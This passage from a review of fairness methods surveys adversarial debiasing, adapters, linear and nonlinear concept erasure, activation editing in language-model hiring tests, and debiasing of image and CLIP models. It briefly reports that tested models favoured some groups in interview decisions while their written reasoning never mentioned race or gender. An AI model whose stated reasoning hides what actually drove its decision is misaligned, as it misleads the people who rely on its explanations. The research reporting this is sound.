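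The method is also universal in a narrower sense than LAFTR, because the developer must name the outcome columns before training, whereas LAFTR is meant to cover outcomes not yet recorded. The method must be trained separately for each new dataset or generator.

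## Pretrained language models: debiasing once before many uses

LAFTR's data owner shares a fixed representation Z, whereas developers who work with text usually share a whole pretrained language model. This is a network that has learned to predict missing or following words from a large body of text. Others then adapt it, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. If debiasing survived fine-tuning, one organisation could debias a model once, and its users would not need their own group labels. But the guarantees for a fixed Z no longer apply, because fine-tuning changes the encoder that computes Z.

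### An adversary during pretraining

Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, tried this on BERT, with gender as the sensitive attribute. BERT learns by filling in masked words. The researchers continued this training on the first sentences of online biographies and added an adversary that predicted the person's gender from BERT's representation. Gradient reversal trained BERT to make that prediction less accurate. The researchers froze ten of the model's 13 layers and discarded the adversary afterwards. The procedure took about 18 hours and covered at most 7.1 million words, whereas training BERT from scratch takes at least 40 passes through 3.3 billion words.

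They trained a control model on the same kind of text without the adversary. All the models then completed sentence openings from BOLD, a collection of about 24,000 taken from Wikipedia. One classifier scored the sentiment of each completion and another scored its regard, meaning how favourably it treats the person described. The table shows z-scores for the difference between completions about women and about men. A score above 1.96 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

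| Model | Perplexity | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 14.07 | 2.81 | 5.43 | 1.43 | 4.20 |
| Further training, no adversary | 9.72 | 3.30 | 2.61 | 0.80 | 4.34 |
| Adversary, λ = 1 | 9.78 | 0.95 | 3.02 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Adversary, λ = 3 | 9.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Wikipedia's own endings | – | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.04 |

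Further training accounts for all of the gain in perplexity and most of the gain in positive sentiment. The adversary's clearest effects were on negative sentiment and positive regard, and with λ = 1 the model did slightly worse than the control on the other two measures. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, not the size of the gap.

Ernst and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from other biographies in the same collection. The debiased models had smaller gaps in true positive rate between men and women than the original BERT and the control, but they were less accurate. Some of that loss came from freezing more than ten layers during fine-tuning. The researchers did this to preserve the debiasing, because the adversary had changed only the last three layers, which ordinary fine-tuning would have retrained. With so many layers frozen, the method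 is close to sharing a fixed representation again. A simpler method, which discarded some of the occupation data to make the rest more balanced, achieved the best tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. But it needs group labels for the final task, which debiasing before release is meant to make unnecessary.

### Whether the effect survives fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one dataset with a debiasing method. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without debiasing. They also trained a comparison model through both stages without debiasing, to separate the effect of debiasing from that of extra training.

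In one test, both datasets contained tweets labelled for abusive content. The researchers measured false alarms on a separate collection of tweets in African American English. They counted every flagged tweet as a mistake because few such tweets are abusive.

| Training | False alarms | Accuracy on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 21.2% | 91.5% |
| Second dataset only, with an adversary | 22.5% | 91.1% |
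| Both datasets, no adversary | 21.0% | 91.3% |
| Both datasets, adversary on the first | 18.8% | 91.2% |

Debiasing on the first dataset reduced false alarms by about two points, while an adversary on the second dataset did not help. Other tests were less favourable. Jin and colleagues debiased a model while it learned to predict occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They compared its scores on sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. The gap was 8.0 points for a model that had skipped the occupation task, 10.5 for one that had learned it without debiasing and 9.3 for the debiased one. Debiasing removed about half of the increase caused by the occupation training.

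Adversarial training produced unusable models for hate speech classifiers that react to words such as "Muslim", so Jin and colleagues instead penalised the classifier for relying on such words. Transferring the penalised model to a second hate speech dataset lowered one measure of disparity between groups from 11.5 to 6.9. Transfer without the penalty lowered it to 8.3, and using the penalty directly on the second dataset lowered it to 3.8. A single model meant to cover three kinds of bias was even less stable, and one version failed on the pronoun task in five of six runs. Jin and colleagues conclude that debiasing in advance does not work as well as debiasing on the final task but is easier for more people to use.

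Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, are much more sceptical. They also used RoBERTa, to predict occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's word embeddings, replaced all its weights with random ones, or applied SentDebias, which subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along estimated bias directions.

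SentDebias reduced the pretrained model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she". But the fine-tuned classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he", no matter how strongly the researchers had applied SentDebias. The fine-tuning data appeared to be the main cause. In a regression, a 10 percent higher share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent higher ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio.

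Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the fine-tuning data. They evened out the pronouns within each occupation and removed identity terms from the toxic comments, but the pretrained model's disparities hardly changed. Removing the terms reduced disparities only in a model that started from random weights. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from the web how people use words such as "gay", and applied that knowledge even when the word was missing from the fine-tuning data.

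These findings mostly fit together but differ on how much benefit to expect. Jin and colleagues debiased the model on a task similar to the final one, with labels that showed where the classifier went wrong, and found modest but real gains. Steed and colleagues changed general word associations without reference to any task and found almost no gain. They regard their results as broadly consistent with Jin's, since both show that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned before. Neither team tested an adversary during general pretraining, so Ernst's result isn't directly comparable, and it depended on frozen layers. Freezing isn't a reliable safeguard either, since false alarms rose from 18.8 to 35.2 percent when Jin and colleagues froze the debiased encoder in the test with tweets.

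### Adapters: debiasing that users can switch off

A model that has lost all information about gender may be worse at tasks that need it. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search engine, which should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO but not when they ask about early symptoms of pregnancy.

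DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules) keeps debiasing separate from the language model. An adapter is a small network inserted between the layers of a larger network whose weights stay fixed. Training has three stages.

1. One adapter learns the task.
2. For each sensitive attribute, another adapter learns only to defeat an adversary, through gradient reversal.
3. With all the adapters frozen, a fusion layer learns how much weight to give each one, using the task loss and the adversaries' losses together.

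Removing the debiasing adapters and the fusion layer restores the original classifier. DAM trains about 25 million weights for BERT, compared with 113 million for adversarial training of the whole model.

Kumar and colleagues tested DAM on predicting occupations from biographies, detecting hate speech in tweets, and predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, followed by the accuracy of a newly trained probe for the sensitive attribute, averaged over the groups. Chance accuracy for the probe is 50 percent for gender and race and 20 percent for age, which has five categories.

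| Task and attribute | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with adversaries | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender | 85.1% / 67.2% | 84.2% / 58.4% | 84.9% / 58.9% |
| Hate speech, race | 84.8% / 95.9% | 84.2% / 73.0% | 84.8% / 73.5% |
| Mention, gender | 92.2% / 71.1% | 92.4% / 52.0% | 92.4% / 51.6% |
| Mention, age | 92.2% / 42.3% | 92.4% / 27.4% | 92.4% / 22.0% |

DAM matched ordinary adversarial training at hiding single attributes and was better at hiding age when the model had to hide both gender and age. Probes still recovered race from the hate speech classifier about 73 percent of the time under both methods. The race labels came from the tweets' dialect, so the text contained evidence of race.

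The adapters are reversible, but the researchers trained new ones for each dataset, so these experiments do not show that the adapters can be reused. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the debiasing would hold in other domains, since an adversary removes only the correlations present in its training data. They also point out that hiding an attribute does not ensure that a model works equally well for every group, and they report no error rates by group.

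### Replacing the adversary with a formula

Concept erasure changes a finished representation Z so that a probe can no longer predict A from it. The most common version protects only against linear probes, which predict A from a weighted sum of the numbers in Z. This narrower aim makes exact solutions possible.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A developer trains a linear probe to predict A from Z, then scales the probe's weights to length one to get a vector w. Replacing each Z with Z − (w·Z)w removes the component of Z along w. A new linear probe can often still beat chance using another direction, so the developer repeats the process until none can. The product of all the projections is a single matrix that can be applied to any new Z.

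Each projection also discards other information. When Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, the accuracy of their gender probe fell to 50.5 percent, almost chance, but accuracy in predicting occupations was only 66 percent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that one well-chosen projection protects against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. For two groups, the direction to remove is the difference between their average representations. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can do better than guessing.

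Many projections satisfy this condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is the one that changes Z least on average. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, describe it as the solution to

minimise E‖PZ − Z‖² subject to P Cov(Z, A) = 0,

where P is the projection matrix and Cov(Z, A) holds the covariance of each number in Z with the sensitive attribute. LEACE first rescales Z so that its numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, a step called whitening. It then removes the direction that covaries with A and reverses the whitening. All of this takes one calculation, with no training and no adversary.

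If the sensitive attribute and the label are related, the direction that LEACE removes also carries information about the task. Holsteg and colleagues therefore add a second condition, P Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, Y), which keeps the covariance with the label unchanged. They call the method SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE.

As an invented example, suppose Z has two whitened numbers, z₁ and z₂. Their covariances are 0.2 and 0 with A, and 0.15 and 0.2 with Y. LEACE turns (z₁, z₂) into (0, z₂). SPLICE turns it into (0.75z₂, z₂), which also has no covariance with A but keeps the covariances of 0.15 and 0.2 with Y. If a fixed classifier computes 3z₁ + 4z₂, its output has a covariance of 1.25 with Y before erasure, 0.8 after LEACE and 1.25 after SPLICE.

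However, both outputs contain only z₂. A new linear classifier trained on either one would make the same predictions, because it can rescale z₂. Holsteg and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided that the new classifier is trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights. SPLICE therefore helps mainly when the rest of the model stays fixed, which is usual with large language models.

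They tested SPLICE on Llama models with prompts about occupations, estimating how much stereotypes and factual gender influenced the choice between "he" and "she". "Plumber" has a male stereotype, while "waiter" is male by definition. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 before erasure, 0.88 after LEACE and 0.82 after SPLICE, where 1 means no effect. For factual gender, the figures were 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual effect from 15.7 to 24.3, so keeping the covariance does not keep the model's behaviour the same. The method also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

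### What linear erasure leaves behind

Nonlinear probes can find information that linear erasure leaves behind. In Lechner and colleagues' example, two features reveal the group only when combined. Each feature has the same average in both groups, so LEACE would change nothing, and a small neural network could still identify everyone's group. Kumar and colleagues found a milder case in real text, where a two-layer probe still identified race from the hate speech representation with 70 percent accuracy after INLP.

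Protection can also fail for people outside the data used to calculate the projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the averages from that data are only estimates, so a probe may predict new people's protected attribute better than chance.

Even perfect erasure, against every kind of probe, leaves what the same paper calls conditional leakage. If A and Y are related and Z still helps to predict Y, then Z must carry information about A among people with the same label. In the earlier example of two hundred applicants, accepting 35 people from each group makes acceptance independent of group. But all 15 of the qualified applicants whom this rule rejects are blue, so anyone who knows that a rejected applicant is qualified also knows the applicant's group. No eraser can avoid this conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

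Researchers have also developed nonlinear erasers, but these also remove some useful information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), probe accuracy fell to near chance only as the method discarded more dimensions of the representation. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the attribute gradually and measure how much useful information is lost. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep different kinds of information more separate.

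### Editing large models in hiring tests

Many people use language models by writing instructions instead of fine-tuning them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in names or pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. The instructions told the models to ignore race and gender. This worked in simple tests. Once the prompt included a real company's name, location and culture, or limited interviews to the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic cue had reversed the decision.

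Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal representations while the models ran. At each layer, they averaged the representations of prompts about each group, took the difference between the averages, and scaled it by how much each number varies. This gave them a direction for race or gender. They then moved every representation to the midpoint between the group averages along that direction. For example, if one group averages 4 and the other 2, they set every representation to 3 along that direction.

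The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in four models with 12 to 27 billion weights. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in the smallest. The directions came from artificial prompts that named people's demographic groups or hinted at them, but the edit also worked on real résumés, even when the only cue was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mostly white college. This is stronger evidence of transfer than most adversarial methods have, though it covers only two racial groups, two genders and hiring decisions without detailed job descriptions. The tests also did not measure whether error rates were equal across groups, which is a different standard from equal treatment of otherwise identical résumés.

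### Transfer across languages without an adversary

*Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) kept adapters and a fusion layer but dropped the adversary. It used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. Some of the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". On these, training rewards "unknown" and penalises any preference among the remaining options. The adapters learned from 500 examples in each of five categories, such as age and religion, about 4 percent of the training data.

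The debiased model answered 94 to 100 percent of ambiguous English questions correctly, including those in categories it had not trained on. An earlier method, BMBI, scored 28 to 67 percent. Rani and colleagues then trained adapters for a multilingual model on English questions alone and tested the model on a Korean version of BBQ, where it answered 84 percent of questions correctly.

| Korean questions | Ambiguous, before → after | Enough information, before → after |
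|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 45 → 100% | 31 → 68% |
| Age | 47 → 96% | 56 → 77% |
| Nationality | 53 → 71% | 56 → 82% |
| Religion | 44 → 62% | 81 → 81% |

On ambiguous questions, the result was weakest for religion, although religion was one of the training categories. The model may mainly have learned to choose "unknown" when evidence is missing, a skill that does not depend on the group or the language. Some of the gain may also come from learning the question format, since the debiased model is compared with the original pretrained model. On other language tasks, the debiased English models often scored close to chance, so those results provide little evidence about wider use.

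### Whether adversaries still have a place at this scale

Other methods seem to have largely replaced adversarial training for debiasing large language models. Holsteg and colleagues trace the shift to Elazar and Goldberg's finding that probes could still recover attributes after adversarial training, which led many researchers to settle for provable protection against linear probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) adds that nonlinear adversaries often fail to remove an attribute completely and can be unstable to train.

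Adversarial debiasing also takes more computation. It needs many training steps through the model being debiased, while Karvonen and Marks needed only group averages, for models up to about 250 times the size of BERT. Both approaches require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models as a service rarely provide. Recent adversarial debiasing work on text mostly concerns classifiers for a single task, such as Talukdar and colleagues' hate speech detector.

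## Photographs: image classifiers and vision-language models

A photograph can show a person's sex in the face, hair and clothes, and hint at it through nearby objects. An image classifier learns from all these pixels, so its developers can't remove this information by deleting a column, as they could with a table. They could instead collect equal numbers of photographs of men and women for every label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found that this barely helped, and then put an adversary inside the network.

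### Balanced photographs and an adversary inside the network

The experiments used two collections of photographs: COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of everyday object, and imSitu, which has labels for what people are doing. The imSitu photographs show women cooking twice as often as men, but a classifier trained on them predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

To measure this tendency across all labels, the researchers trained probes to guess a person's gender. On COCO, a probe given only the correct object labels was right 67.7 percent of the time, because some objects appear more often with one gender. A probe given only the classifier's outputs was right 70.5 percent of the time. Because the classifier's mistakes should have hidden some of this information, the researchers also randomly changed the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier.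 A probe given these altered labels was right only 60.5 percent of the time. The researchers called the 9.9-point difference between the last two results bias amplification.

The table also gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
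|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Balanced data | 10.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.3 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| Whole people blacked out | 5.3 | 41.8 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversary | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Balancing the data left amplification unchanged, probably because of unlabelled features. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children appear in many of the cooking photographs and appear more often with women across the whole collection. The classifier may treat children as a sign of cooking and so predict cooking more often for women.

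The best adversary took its input from the network's last convolutional layer, the last one that scans the image for patterns. It cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by two thirds on imSitu, and lowered F1 by 1.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. The researchers trained the classifier first, then the adversary, then both together. In another version, an extra network learned to mask parts of the photograph itself. It often covered faces or clothing and left objects such as skis visible, but it reduced amplification on COCO only to 8.0.

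The probes used only the classifier's outputs, so gender may have remained detectable in the inner layers. The researchers also checked that accuracy did not fall much for any single object or activity, but this does not show whether it fell more for men or for women.

### Colour, grayscale and simpler changes to training

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared adversaries with other changes to training. To control the bias exactly, they studied colour instead of gender. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. For five classes, they kept 95 percent of the images in colour and turned the rest gray. For the other five, they did the reverse. They tested each network on a colour copy and a grayscale copy of every test image, so a network that used colour to guess the class would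 lose accuracy.

An ordinary network classified 89.0 percent of the colour test images correctly, but a network trained only on grayscale images classified 93.0 percent of them correctly. The researchers then tried several remedies.

- Oversampling shows the network the rare combinations of class and colour more often.
- One adversary reads the network's features, and training pushes its guesses towards even odds (the confusion loss). Another uses the projection rule of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell on the network's final scores.
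- A joint classifier predicts class and colour together, then corrects for how common each combination was in training.
- Separate classifiers share one network. One learns only from colour images and the other only from grayscale images, and the researchers add their scores for each test image.

The last column below gives the share of the more common type, colour or grayscale, among the images a network assigned to each class, averaged over classes. It would be 50 percent if colour had no influence.

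| Training | Accuracy | Share from the more common type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 57.4% |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 56.6% |
| Adversary, confusion loss | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| Adversary, projection rule | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Joint classifier | 90.3% | 54.0% |
| Separate classifiers | 92.0% | 50.4% |

Both adversaries reduced accuracy by more than four points, and their predictions depended on colour slightly more than the ordinary network's did. The separate classifiers did best. Five classes dominate the colour images and the other five dominate the grayscale ones, so the two classifiers favour different classes, and adding their scores largely cancels these biases.

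Wang, Qinami and colleagues argue that hiding the attribute also makes the classes harder to tell apart. When they plotted the network's representations, the adversary had mixed colour and grayscale images together, as intended, but the ten classes also overlapped. They then trained a network only on colour images, so that colour could not help it distinguish the classes. A linear probe on its representation could still separate colour from grayscale images 82 percent of the time. Learning to recognise objects therefore produces features that also reveal colour, and an adversary that removes those features makes recognition harder. They compare this to the word "nurse" on a loan application, which suggests the applicant's sex but is also information the bank needs.

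The skewed training data make the conflict worse. If the representation were independent of colour, any classifier built on it would assign the same share of colour and grayscale images to the first five classes. These classes make up 95 percent of the colour training images and 5 percent of the grayscale ones, so the classifier would misclassify at least 45 percent of the training images. An adversary that also received the true class, as for equalized odds, would not force these errors, but the adversaries here seem to have received only features or scores. They also did not hide colour completely, since a probe's accuracy in guessing it fell from 99.0 to 78.2 percent, where chance is 50.

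The ranking was similar on CelebA, which has about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as smiling. On average, 80 percent of the people with a given attribute are of the same sex. The researchers measured how well each network ranked photographs with an attribute above those without it, giving men and women equal weight. The ordinary network scored 74.7 out of 100, the adversarial one 71.9 after an extensive search for good settings, and the separate classifiers 76.3. Oversampling scored highest, at 77.6. The researchers expect oversampling to work well when the groups look fairly alike and the dataset is large. It did worse than ordinary training when they replaced the grayscale images with pictures from a different collection.

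### When both groups lose

Averages over men and women do not show which group's performance falls. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) measured this for 13 CelebA attributes. The table averages over the attributes, and its two parts come from different software with different baselines.

| Method | True positive rate, better-served group | True positive rate, worse-served group | Gap | Accuracy, worse-served group |
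|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one model for all attributes | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 points | 89.5% |
| Adversary, confusion loss | 59.6% | 40.7% | 18.9 | 88.1% |
| Separate classifiers | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 | 88.9% |
| Ordinary, one model per attribute | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 | 90.1% |
| Penalty on the gap | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 | 87.9% |
| Extra synthetic photographs | 73.4% | 58.3% | 15.1 | 90.4% |

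The adversary lowered the true positive rate of both groups and widened the gap between them. The penalty narrowed the gap by more than two thirds, but it did so by making the model miss more true cases in both groups. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, in which at least one group keeps its results.

Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the capacity of image networks. A small model makes many mistakes on its training data, so a fairness method can shift them from one group to another. A large image network can classify nearly all its training photographs correctly, so its error rates there are already about zero for both men and women. The remaining gap is in generalization, or how well the network does on new photographs, and a method that uses only the training data cannot detect it. A method can still narrow the gap by making the network worse, because a classifier that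 guesses at random satisfies equal opportunity.

An equalized odds adversary that takes Ŷ and Y as inputs would have the same problem. If Ŷ always matches Y on the training photographs, it adds no information beyond Y. This argument does not apply to demographic parity, which a perfect classifier can violate.

Zietlow and colleagues therefore tried to improve generalization by using an image generator to blend similar photographs with the same label into new ones. Of the fairness methods in their main comparison, only this one raised the worse-served group's accuracy, but the gain was small, and that group's true positive rate fell. When they instead treated each combination of sex and attribute as a group and generated more photographs for whichever group was doing worst, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points.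 Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. They recommend judging models by the error rate of the worst-served group and collecting more data for it.

### A benchmark that rules out harm

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. Four contain photographs of people, two contain skin lesions, and one, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water backgrounds. The adversarial method was LAFTR, which Madras and colleagues applied to insurance records.

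The researchers searched for the best settings separately for each method on each dataset. They tried two optimizers (rules for updating a network's weights) and a range of learning rates and method-specific settings, which took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. For ordinary training, the baseline, they chose the model closest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy any candidate achieved for each group. For every other method, they looked for a model that beat the baseline for both groups. If none existed, they accepted one that raised accuracy for the worse-served group but lowered it for the other, or failing that, the one closest to the baseline.

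The table shows how five of the methods did on test data, as a number of datasets out of seven. For the skin lesions, accuracy means AUROC.

| Method | Both groups gained | Better-served group gained, other lost | Accuracy gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random changes to training images) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| FSCL (similar representations for the same class across groups) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
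| LAFTR (adversary) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GroupDRO (extra weight for the group with the most errors) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| GapReg (penalty on the gap) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

RandAugment makes random changes to training images, such as rotating or shifting them. It was not designed for fairness and needs no group labels in training, yet it was the only method that helped both groups on every dataset. It raised overall accuracy by only 0.15 to 1.6 points, and on five datasets the accuracy gap grew slightly because the better-served group gained more. The result fits Zietlow and colleagues' theory, and in their tests RandAugment raised the worse-served group's accuracy more than the synthetic photographs did. FSCL has the strongest case for improving fairness without harm, since it often helped both groups and narrowed the gap.

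LAFTR's results varied widely. On Facet, where the task was to detect whether a person's face was visible, it raised the worse-served group's accuracy from 64.3 to 68.6 percent, more than any other method did. On one of the skin-lesion datasets, it widened the gap in AUROC between younger and older patients from 4.1 to 6.2 points.

Tan and colleagues found that the optimizer and the choice of pretrained weights affect both accuracy and fairness. This makes the CIFAR comparison less certain, because Wang, Qinami and colleagues used the Adam optimizer for their adversarial networks and SGD for the others. Tan and colleagues also warn that tests like Waterbirds can make methods look too good, since many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there but not on the photographs of people. The colour test may have the same weakness.

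*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far fairness methods can narrow the gender gap in positive predictions when developers accept some loss of performance. The task was to predict which people in CelebA photographs the annotators had labelled "attractive". For each method, the comparison used the settings with the smallest gap that kept at least 95 percent of ordinary training's average precision, a measure of ranking quality. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversarial method narrowed the gap from 52.8 to 45.9 points, and average precision rose slightly, from 84.5 to 84.9. All seven other fairness methods narrowed the gap further.

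The two groups' base rates differ by 40 points, so their error rates must add up to at least 40 points minus the gap in positive predictions. This sets no minimum while the gap is above 40 points, which explains why the first part of the improvement did not reduce performance. *FAIRSPLIT*'s own method reached a gap of 18.3 points, so its two error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points, and its average precision fell to 80.4.

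The method divides the numbers in Z into two sets and lets the classifier use only one. It pushes information about gender into the other set, using a direct statistical measure of dependence instead of an adversary. A nonlinear probe could still recover gender from the set that the classifier uses, but that set could be reused for another task. The researchers learned it for predicting high cheekbones, using features from a frozen CLIP model, and then trained a new classifier on it to predict age. The gap in positive predictions was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for ordinary training.

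### One edit for classification, search and image generation

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of length one in the same space, where a photograph lies close to a sentence describing it. Developers can use CLIP without further training. To classify a photograph, they compare it with sentences such as "a photo of a doctor". To search a collection, they rank its photographs by similarity to a query. Some image generators use CLIP's text encoder to process the user's prompt.

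These models are also less accurate for some groups than for others. When Tan and colleagues used CLIP to detect wavy hair in CelebA, its accuracy differed by 16.0 points between men and women, compared with 6.8 points for a small network trained on the task. Two methods for debiasing CLIP reduced the gap only to 15.6 and 13.7 points. Among models that answer questions about images, larger ones were not reliably fairer. The average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points between the 7- and 34-billion-parameter models in the LLaVA family, but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points between the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

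Early work on debiasing vision-language models used adversaries. DeAR trains a small network to adjust CLIP's image vectors until a classifier can no longer predict the sensitive attribute, and PromptArray learns extra vectors to place before the text query for the same purpose. Both need images with group labels. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this training with a formula.

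1. A language model rewrites the prompt for each group, for example as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with several alternative wordings.
2. CLIP turns these sentences into vectors, and the method averages them for each group. The difference between the averages is the gender direction.
3. The method splits the vector to be debiased, whether it comes from a sentence or a photograph, into a part along the gender direction, of length p, and a part at right angles to it, of length q.
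4. It shortens the gender part to length α and rescales the other part so that the whole vector again has length one.

Setting α to zero would remove the gender part completely, as several earlier methods do, but would also move the vector furthest from its original meaning. Lian and colleagues choose the α at which the share of the gender part that remains equals the share of this maximum loss that the vector suffers:

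α = (E − q√(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²), where E = p + (1 − q)/p.

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.8. Then α is 0.24, so 40 percent of the gender part remains. The debiased vector's similarity to the original is 0.92, compared with 0.80 after complete removal. For any vector, the formula leaves between about 38 and 50 percent of the gender part.

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of task. In the classification test, the groups were combinations of sex and age.

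| Task | Fairness measure | Original → debiased | Performance measure | Original → debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying hair colour in CelebA | Average gap in true positive rate between pairs of groups, for the worse class | 45.0 → 40.1 points | F1 | 54.0 → 56.5 |
| Searching Flickr30K photographs | Over-representation of one gender in the results | 1.23 → 1.13 times its share | Matching photograph in the top five | 91.0 → 90.4% |
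| Generating images of 34 occupations | Average share of the more common gender | 84 → 78% | Images of the right gender when the prompt names it | 75.4 → 74.6% |

The search results improved most. PromptArray achieved about the same balance there, but found the matching photograph only 87.2 percent of the time. For image generation, completely removing the gender part from the text vectors gave the same 78 percent, but only 53.4 percent of the images then showed the gender named in the prompt. The new method's images also matched their prompts less well than the original generator's, with an automatic score of 24.2 compared with 32.8. In classification, most of the original gap remained.

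Lian and colleagues pursue the same goal as adversarial debiasing, a representation that favours no group, but without an adversary, training or group labels. In their tests, methods with trained networks or labelled data had no consistent advantage, and those trained on close-up faces did poorly on photographs of whole scenes. Their approach loses some protection, because a vector that is equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor" may still reveal gender to a probe that uses other directions. Their guarantee limits how far the vectors move but does not cover accuracy on any particular task.

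Removing one bias can also strengthen another, which researchers call the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Rescaling vectors is one way this can happen. Suppose a vector of length one has a race part of length 0.6 and a gender part of length 0.3. Removing the race part leaves a vector of length 0.8, and stretching it back to length one increases the gender part to 0.375. Lian and colleagues' formula also stretches the rest of the vector, though slightly less.

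WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), a method from researchers at MIT, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Google, is designed to avoid this. According to MIT News in *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*, it rotates the coordinates that seem responsible for a bias to a different angle, rather than deleting them, so that the model can no longer distinguish the groups within a given concept. Rotation changes directions but not lengths, so it can leave the model's other relationships intact. The researchers found that WRING significantly reduced the targeted bias without increasing others. Like the closed-form method, it needs no further training of the model, but so far it works mainly with CLIP-type models and has not been extended to models that generate text.

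## COVID-19 screening in four hospital groups: fairness at a new site

Most tests of adversarial debiasing use new records from the same collection that supplied the training data. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* instead trained a COVID-19 screening model on patients in Oxford, then applied it at three other hospital groups in England. The paper also states that the method "can be generalized to any outcomes, models, and definitions of fairness".

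### The screening model and its adversary

Jenny Yang and colleagues at the University of Oxford wanted to help emergency departments rule out COVID-19 quickly. Their predictor is a small neural network that uses 26 routine measurements: six vital signs, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, and 20 blood results, such as white cell count. Some earlier versions of the screen also used blood gas tests, but the researchers left them out because hospitals do not perform them on everyone.

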